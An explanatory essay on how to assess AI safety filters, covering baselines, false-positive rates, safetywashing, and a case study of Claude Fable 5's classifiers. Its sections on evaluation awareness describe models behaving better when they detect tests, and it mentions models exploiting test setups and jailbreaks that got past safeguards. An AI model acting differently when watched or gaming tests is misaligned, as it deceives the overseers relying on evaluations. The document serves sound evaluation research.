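Medical researchers often compare a drug with a placebo. The equivalent for a filter is a sham filter that blocks the same share of requests at random. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful and a filter blocks 500 requests, including 95 of the harmful ones.

| | Real filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 500 | 500 |
| Block rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 95 | 0.05 on average |
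| Harmless requests blocked | 405 | About 500 |

With a million requests a month, the random filter would catch a harmful one about once every 20 months. A developer who reported only the block rate would publish the same number for both filters.

Beating the random filter is a minimum requirement. A random filter would catch two of the 100 harmful requests only 0.12% of the time, but a safeguard that caught two would still miss the other 98. An assessor should therefore decide in advance how large an effect the safeguard needs to have, just as the non-inferiority margin sets how large a loss is acceptable.

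A stricter test compares the filter with a sham that blocks requests at random within the subject the filter is supposed to guard. If 10,000 of the million requests concern chemistry and include all 100 harmful ones, blocking 500 of them at random would catch 5 harmful requests on average. A filter that reacted only to chemical vocabulary would do about as well. If the real filter catches 95 with the same number of blocks, that shows it can tell dangerous chemistry questions from ordinary ones.

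Wang and colleagues found a published benchmark on which a sham does well. R-Judge gives a model records of what AI agents did and has it label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model finds with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share s of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2 × s ÷ (1 + s)

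In R-Judge, s is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on unsafe records and its accuracy on safe records. On that measure, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Strictness and equal false-positive rates

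If a filter caused the fall in harm, changing its blocking threshold should change how much harm gets through. If it doesn't, something else, such as the model's own refusals, probably caused the fall. The same check works for training. Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model became safer as they increased the number of refusal training examples from none to ten to a thousand.

A stricter setting nearly always catches more harmful requests because it blocks more of everything, so an assessor also has to check how many harmless requests it blocks. The invented figures below show the share of harmful requests caught by two filters, and by a third that blocks at random, at four false-positive rates (the share of harmless requests blocked).

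| False-positive rate | Filter A | Filter B | Random filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80% | 45% | 0.01% |
| 0.04% | 95% | 70% | 0.04% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Suppose the maker of filter A sells it set to block 0.04% of harmless requests (its false-positive rate) and advertises that it catches 95% of harmful ones. The maker of filter B sets its false-positive rate to 2% and advertises 98%. Filter A catches more harmful requests at any given false-positive rate. Filter B's advertised figure is higher only because its setting blocks more harmless requests, about 20,000 per million compared with about 400 for filter A. Buyers should therefore compare filters at the same false-positive rate. If one filter catches more at low rates and the other at high rates, the buyer should compare them at the highest rate he or she would accept.

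The same problem affects comparisons between models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Like Cui and colleagues, they found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A high refusal score may therefore mean only that a model refuses more requests of all kinds.

### Realistic use

A test set often contains as many harmful requests as harmless ones, whereas in real traffic harmful requests are rare. On 500 requests of each kind, filter B at its 2% setting would block 490 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so 98% of its blocks would be correct. On the million requests in the earlier example, the same filter would block 98 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only 0.5% of its blocks would be correct. A developer who reports how often a filter's blocks are correct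 should also say what share of the requests was harmful.

Real traffic shows which requests a filter blocks, but not which harmful requests it misses. In the example, filter A leaves 5 harmful requests among the 999,500 it lets through. A specialist who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing one or more. A practical alternative is to send known harmful requests through the live product from test accounts, mixed in with ordinary ones. If the filter caught 285 of 300, its true catch rate would probably lie between about 92% and 97%, provided the planted requests resemble real ones.

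These trials should use the customer's own standing instructions and whole sessions, as in the tests for over-refusal. Whole sessions matter because a safeguard may stop a request made in one message but miss the same request spread over ten.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers often publish none of these comparisons and instead report that a new model scores higher than the last one on a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores measure anything separate from general capability.

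They began with 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and PIQA, and made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread. A standard method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + w₁₂ × z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Among the 26 chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in all 12 columns.

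Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
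| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
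| WMDP, in three fields | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. The list includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

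A company that trains a larger model without adding a safeguard will therefore probably see its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores rise, and it can announce that the new model is safer. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing". Users benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, but the model may be no more constrained than before. A model can correctly label an act as wrong, as ETHICS requires, and still help someone commit it. If the company adds that the safety improvement did not reduce performance, the claim is true but uninformative, because better performance produced the improvement.

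The WMDP results show that more capable models contain more information that could help an attacker, so a safeguard tested on last year's model may have had little to prevent. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the on/off test on each new model, using tasks that the model can do without the safeguard.

Comparing the same model with and without the safeguard largely avoids the problem that Ren and colleagues describe, because general capability then changes only if the safeguard changes it. In the realignment experiment described earlier, for example, Qwen2.5-7B became more truthful but worse at mathematics. Although more capable models are usually more truthful, a general gain in capability is unlikely to explain that result.

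Ren and colleagues put less trust in this remedy. They argue that researchers easily ignore a norm of holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular, and they prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Its creators included one set of questions only as a contrast, and results on that set correlate with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety. Their pessimism seems justified for the field as a whole, but a buyer assessing one product can insist on comparing the same model with the safeguard on and off.

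### Objections and later studies

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study on the forum LessWrong, and readers raised several objections. One was that the correlations describe the models that happened to exist. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so the two scores could rise together even if capability does nothing for safety. A researcher could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing models selectively. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

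Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't show how large the differences are. If all models score between 70 and 72 on a safety benchmark, their order may follow capability perfectly, but a safeguard that raises the score to 90 would still stand out. The co-author accepted this too. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and a benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

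Later studies support the main finding but also complicate it. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same safety label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative, meaning more capable models did worse. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning than to other tests of bias. In one question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that names John may be biased or reason badly.

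Desai and colleagues also found that benchmark results tended to agree more when the benchmarks shared a scoring format than when they were said to measure the same thing. A developer can therefore change a safety result by choosing a multiple-choice test over one with written answers. Their main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, which partly addresses the objection about the choice of models.

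Wang and colleagues show that correlations between benchmark scores are unstable when they are based on few models. Among their first seven models, those that did well at recognising safe records in R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another, so capability alone does not determine how safe a model is.

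### Fixed questions

Even an on/off test can overstate protection if its questions are fixed. Once a benchmark is public, a model or filter may be trained on its questions and then do better on them than on new questions of the same kind. *EvalSafetyGap* gives this as a reason to protect or update test sets. It also cites cases where leading models exploited the test setup or visible test cases instead of completing the task.

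A test result can be too high even if nobody trained the safeguard on the test questions. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a filter on the same 100 harmful requests and keeps the best. If every version really catches 90% and their errors are unrelated, the winner will catch about 94 by luck, but only about 90 of 100 new requests. The developer should therefore freeze the filter before outsiders write the final test questions, and should publish a confidence interval with the result. Reporting uncertainty is still unusual. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

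Fixed questions also don't test how the safeguard handles people who change their request after a refusal. Red-teamers who do this have got past safeguards that stopped nearly all prepared requests.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In an invented example, a model misbehaves on 10% of requests, and new safety training prevents this only when the model detects a test. It detects 80% of test requests and misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests. Misbehaviour therefore falls from 10% to 2% in the test, but only to 9.5% in real use. The on/off comparison would greatly overstate the benefit to customers.

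There is some evidence that a model's results change when it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Suppressing those features may have had other effects, so the experiment doesn't prove that recognition alone had kept the model's behaviour good.

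Other results suggest a small or mixed effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how often a model complies depending on whether it believes it is being observed. Only five had a gap above 1%. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look either more or less safe than it is.

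Researchers usually measure whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions them in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's figures for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

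To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. When a prompt reminded it of its identity, the model added the symbol to its answers to nearly every question from MMLU and TruthfulQA, but to between 1% and 20% of its answers in seven sets of safety questions. Exam questions seem to be much easier to recognise than harmful requests, at least for this model. It also added the symbol in 15% of real conversations from WildChat. The researchers then tried three kinds of method for detecting recognition from the model's internal activity, but none was reliable.

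Safety training can change how often a model recognises tests, which would bias a comparison of the model with and without the safeguard. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested. This bias mainly affects safeguards that work through training, because a separate filter does not change the model.

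For those safeguards, an assessor should ask how often each version of the model recognises that it is being tested, measured both from its written reasoning and by asking it afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of recognition barely agree, so one isn't enough. It recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble real use, varying their templates and including control changes that should make no difference. If a safeguard cuts harmful answers by 8 points on the original prompts but by 3 on realistic rewrites, the model may have recognised the originals as tests, or the safeguard may depend on their wording. Either way, the 3-point reduction is the better estimate of what customers get, and the assessor should report it alongside any loss in performance.

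## A full assessment: the safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a good case for a full assessment because it can be compared with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Only approved customers can use Mythos 5, but Anthropic published test results for both models when it launched them on 9 June 2026. Outside testers then measured Fable 5 as customers receive it. Anthropic changed the safeguards four times in the next three months, so each result applies only to the version in use at the time.

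### The claim and its baseline

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building leading AI models, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), users of the company's own apps see a notice when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8. Companies that use the model through its programming interface (API) get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

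When Anthropic claimed "effectively the same" performance for the more than 95% of sessions without a fallback, it also said that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at the company, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic therefore never announced that the safeguards had no effect on performance. It was less careful in its developer documentation. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells customers without access to Mythos 5 that Fable 5 "offers the same capabilities", without making an exception for diverted requests.

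The launch claim includes most of the details needed to test it. The loss measured is in capability, the unit is a session, and the figure covers all users in the company's "early data". Anthropic did not say how large a difference would still count as "effectively the same". The choice of baseline also matters, because "Mythos 5" refers to more than one configuration. The first customers received it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while a planned programme for biologists would lift the biology safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. The system card reports tests of Mythos 5 without these safeguards, so its results are the better baseline.

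This narrow claim is nearly true by construction. If no classifier fires, the same model answers, so performance could differ only if something altered the answers without causing a fallback. (This happened for about two days, as described below.) The claim leaves out the sessions that fell back, where the safeguards reduce performance the most. Even with those sessions included, average performance probably fell very little. If 5% of sessions fell back and Opus 4.8 did 10 points worse in them, the average would drop by half a point.

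### Safeguards off and on

The system card's summary of results gives scores for both versions on four benchmarks. The first two test repairing real software, the third tests using a computer's graphical interface, and the fourth tests working at a command line.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Fable 5, safeguards on | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
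| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and each version tried each problem five times. If those attempts are treated as independent, the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss is 1.5 points, so the claim would pass if the largest acceptable loss were 2 points. However, scores of 95% are near the maximum, which makes a loss hard to detect.

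Terminal-Bench is more informative because the classifiers intervened in 20.9% of its 445 trials, or about 93. In those trials, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If the other trials went as well as they did for Mythos 5, the whole loss of 3.7 points came from these 93, and their average score fell by about 18 points. That is much larger than Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark. The classifiers may have fired mainly on tasks where Mythos 5's lead is largest, or switching models partway through a task may itself lower the score. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the total loss runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 8.2. Anthropic could narrow that interval by publishing the results for each task.

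None of the four benchmarks tests biology or chemistry, where the filters were broadest. Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. It also reported no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, saying they would be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. That saves effort and is reasonable, but readers have to work out the loss themselves from the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

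The gap varies by benchmark. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the scores without tools were 59.0% and 49.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, they were 83.8% and 78.1%. An expert diverted to Opus 4.8 therefore loses 6 to 9 points on these tests but keeps most of Mythos 5's performance, assuming Opus 4.8 handles the task from the start.

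### One model, two scores

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected the results of independent testers. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% is consistent with this, because Anthropic counted sessions of ordinary use, and the index contains far more hard science than most people ask about.

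Vals AI, which tests models on economically valuable tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways. One score included Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5 refused, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

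In each row,

difference = share of questions refused × share of those that Opus 4.8 gets right

Both rows can be true because the two tests contain different questions. The overall index evidently includes very few questions that the classifiers flag. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on three-quarters of the refused tasks, only about 0.3% of the index was refused. GPQA Diamond includes biology, and Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. Fable 5 must have refused every GPQA question that was answered correctly with the fallback but not without it, so it refused at least 37.6% of the test. If Opus 4.8 answered 93% of the refused questions correctly, the share refused was about 40%.

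The two columns also apply to different customers. Someone using Anthropic's app gets the fallback automatically and would see a score of about 93%. A company that connects to the API and doesn't configure a fallback would see about 56%. That lower score moved the model from second place to 94th in Vals AI's ranking. Both customers are using the product correctly, so a report that gave only one score would mislead customers who get the other.

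The score of 93.18% should not reassure a biologist much. Anthropic measured Mythos 5 at 94.1% on the same benchmark, a difference of about two questions in 198, far too small to distinguish from chance. But Anthropic considers the test saturated. Opus 4.8 can answer nearly all of the refused questions, so falling back to it barely lowers the score. The fallback lowers performance more on harder work, where the newer model is noticeably better.

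Testers can also remove the effect of refusals from a model's score by excluding the tasks it refused. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding, reported that Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 92.9 to 92.0 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Tessl disclosed that it had excluded 26 other tasks, which Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those 26 counted as zero for Fable 5, its average would fall to 90.3, about 1.7 points behind Opus 4.8, assuming Opus 4.8 did as well on them as on the rest.

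### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long jobs whose results a program can check. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, helps lead it, according to Snorkel AI, which contributes funding. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. Because the two rates come from different tasks, the 5.2-point gap doesn't establish how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate on diverted tasks.

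That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two percentages come from different tasks. The classifiers diverted tasks by subject, mostly science, and these may be harder or easier than the rest for any model. The safeguards' effect is the difference in performance between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the diverted tasks alone, and outsiders could not run Mythos 5.

A third model provides a rough check on difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% in the comparison with Fable 5's untouched tasks and 24.0% in the comparison with its combined score. If those figures cover the same two sets of tasks, the diverted ones were no harder for GPT-5.5, and the switch to Opus 4.8 may well have lowered Fable 5's score. But there are probably too few tasks to show it. For example, 21 passes in 92 untouched tasks and 3 in 17 diverted ones would produce all of Fable 5's published percentages. One more pass would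 have raised the rate on the diverted tasks to 23.5%, above the rate on the untouched ones.

The testers also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit its combined pass rate of 22.0%. The combined rate is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, so

share diverted = (22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%

Given the rounding in the published figures, the share of tasks diverted could be anywhere from about 13% to 17%. If the safeguards had diverted 35% of tasks, the combined rate would have been 21.0%. The 35% figure may count something else, such as tasks flagged in any of several runs, or one of the numbers may be wrong. An assessor who needs the share should ask for the number of tasks in each group and not quote 35% as the effect of the safeguards until then.

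### A stricter filter in July

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Fable 5, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Access returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

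Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, tested Fable 5 in June and repeated the tests after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* provides the best outside evidence on how much any of these filters reduces performance, because it compares what is nominally the same model under two versions of the safeguards.

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
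| Software: diagnosing faults from a running system's records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional tasks in law, banking and consulting | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall software score fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults, where the score fell by 19 points. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each score came from only 100 attempts. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reported that the model led its nearest rival by about 20 points. By July it was only 9.5 points above Opus 4.8. Mercor detected no loss in legal work, but software engineers who paid twice the price of Opus 4.8 for the newer model had lost about half of its advantage on this test.

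Anthropic may have changed other parts of the service during the suspension, so the classifier may not have caused the drop. Separate scores for diverted and untouched tasks would show whether it did, but Mercor did not publish them. The June version already had filters, so the comparison measures only the effect on performance of making them stricter.

### Weakened answers without notice

At launch, Anthropic treated requests about building leading AI models differently from the others. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful and did not tell the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original system card, which listed the methods: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, and switching in a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about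 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The 0.03% is an average, but the second figure allows a rough estimate for the organisations affected. If 0.1% of organisations sent all of the affected traffic and were of average size, the safeguard weakened 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average, it weakened 3%. The affected sessions involved no fallback, so they presumably counted among the 95% in which Fable 5 was described as "effectively the same" as Mythos 5, a claim that was false for those users.

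Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that objections came within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a tool for his research in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering others, which would concentrate power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said that scientists building AI for work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease might get worse help without knowing it.

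Anthropic restricted this work because it did not want to speed up developers who might build similarly dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It explained why it hid the restriction in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, the company said, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, ready sooner and nearly free of false positives.

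The company reversed the decision within 48 hours and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology did. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic's explanation describes a real trade-off, and a company that cared only about its refusal statistics would have kept the safeguard hidden. But while it was hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could check that false positives were rare. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had limited it, and a tester would have recorded the result as low capability. The visible version probably diverts more harmless requests, but those errors are easier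 to count. Anthropic has not published a false positive rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change hindered the researchers it was meant to satisfy.

### How far the safeguards constrain the model

The cybersecurity classifiers clearly change what the product does. On a benchmark of attacks on a web browser's engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete short offensive tasks, and could start again whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards, and on 5% with Fable 5. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers. But Anthropic designed the tasks so that models weaker than Fable 5 could usually do them, so a lack of ability can't explain the low figure.

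Attackers who adapted their methods did better than fixed tests suggested. One outside partner tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK's AI Security Institute, using manual and automated methods, developed a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. In about two more days, it extended the jailbreak to longer tasks, where it sometimes obtained several harmful steps in a row but could not reliably get a complete task. The institute called these interim results from a short test and warned against using the time it took to compare the safeguards' robustness with that of others.

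A public competition tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, and about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks and no universal one. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions and none succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.15% even if every submission was independent. Participants in both competitions had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, so real attackers would have more freedom. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, not to be unbreakable. The US government's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

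Less is known about the biology classifiers. Vals AI found that they blocked nearly all biology questions, which shows that they were strict, but a filter that reacted to any mention of biology would do the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Such a filter should stop most dangerous requests on the subject, but it also blocks almost all harmless ones.

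A routine over-refusal test would not have shown that loss in performance. On Anthropic's set of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% with the standing instructions used in the Claude app. The test covers the topics in Anthropic's usage policy, a broader range than the new classifiers cover, and it may not count an answer from Opus 4.8 as a refusal.

### Narrower filters and verified access

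On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

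The 85% reduction in fallbacks is an average, and the people worst affected may have gained nothing. Suppose that of every 100 fallbacks at launch, 90 came from everyday questions and 10 from professional research. Removing 85 of the everyday ones would produce the announced figure and leave all 10 professional ones. Anthropic also describes the figure in two different ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, applies it to harmless requests on elementary biology and medicine. Fallbacks in the second group are fewer and easier to fix.

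Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. It did not publish catch rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy rather than leniency.

Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic describes the reduction both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of it came from a change of policy, because users could now have the model look for vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Allowing requests that used to be forbidden lowers the count without making the filter more accurate. The comparison is also with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", presumably the strict July version. If, hypothetically, the July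 classifier doubled the number of interventions, a 60% cut would leave them only 20% below the June level. Even so, the change was noticeable outside Anthropic. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a test of programming with the web framework Ruby on Rails, remarked that the model "does security work now".

Some loss remained. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. The stricter safeguards therefore removed 5.1 points of the model's 8.6-point lead over Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2, the version on sale in November, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a much smaller difference. The two tests cover different work, so these figures don't show that the loss has shrunk.

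Professionals whose work the filters block can now apply for a version with fewer restrictions, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. At launch, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to join "in the coming weeks", and Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5. Twelve weeks later, the company had enrolled its first participants in the life sciences programme, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. During that time, a toxicologist in Brazil could have avoided the filter only by using a different model.

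At first, users could avoid these restrictions by choosing older and cheaper Claude models, but newer ones have begun to carry the same restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because its abilities have grown, and that it passes dual-use requests to Opus 5. As the general models improve, more people will probably encounter these filters, even if each filter becomes more precise.

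### Money, data and time

A false positive that triggers a fallback early in a long conversation can weaken the immediate answer and affect all the work that follows. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that after a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back, and that the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The checks cover everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a document the user did not write can cause the switch.

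The user may also pay for the blocked request. As of September, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers blocked before any answer appeared. The charge was meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic did not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. The user pays extra for the Opus answer, at that model's lower rate, minus a credit for part of the cost of reprocessing the conversation. Anthropic says it charges in the categories where false positives are rarest, but it has not published the false-positive rates.

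The requirement to keep all business traffic for 30 days, which was meant to make Fable 5 safer, reduced privacy and also hindered outside testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps the questions of its reasoning tests secret, declined to run its verified evaluation on the model because that would have left the questions on Anthropic's servers. Buyers therefore lost an independent measurement of the model. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use it without this retention while Anthropic prepares an alternative in which customers store the data themselves.

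Anthropic has not published how much computing or waiting time Fable 5's classifiers add. The cybersecurity classifiers follow the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++, but that system's estimated overhead of about 1% may not apply to them, because a filter that covers a whole subject will send more traffic to the second stage, which uses more computing. Anthropic says it moved people from other teams in the month before the launch and doubled the number working on the cybersecurity safeguards. It did not say how many people that involved or what work they left behind.

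The broad filter also saved time, if Anthropic is right that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed everyone by "weeks or months". The retrained classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which makes the estimate plausible, although a team under pressure to release the model might have finished it sooner. The June suspension should not count as a delay caused by the classifiers, because the government ordered the restrictions on the grounds that the safeguards were too weak. Stronger safeguards might have prevented the interruption.

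The table brings these costs together, with the version or period each one belongs to.

| Cost | Size | Who bore it | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in sessions without a fallback | Close to zero; 95.5% to 95% on SWE-bench Verified | Almost nobody, apart from the AI developers who got weakened answers | Well. The model is the same, and Anthropic's tests agree |
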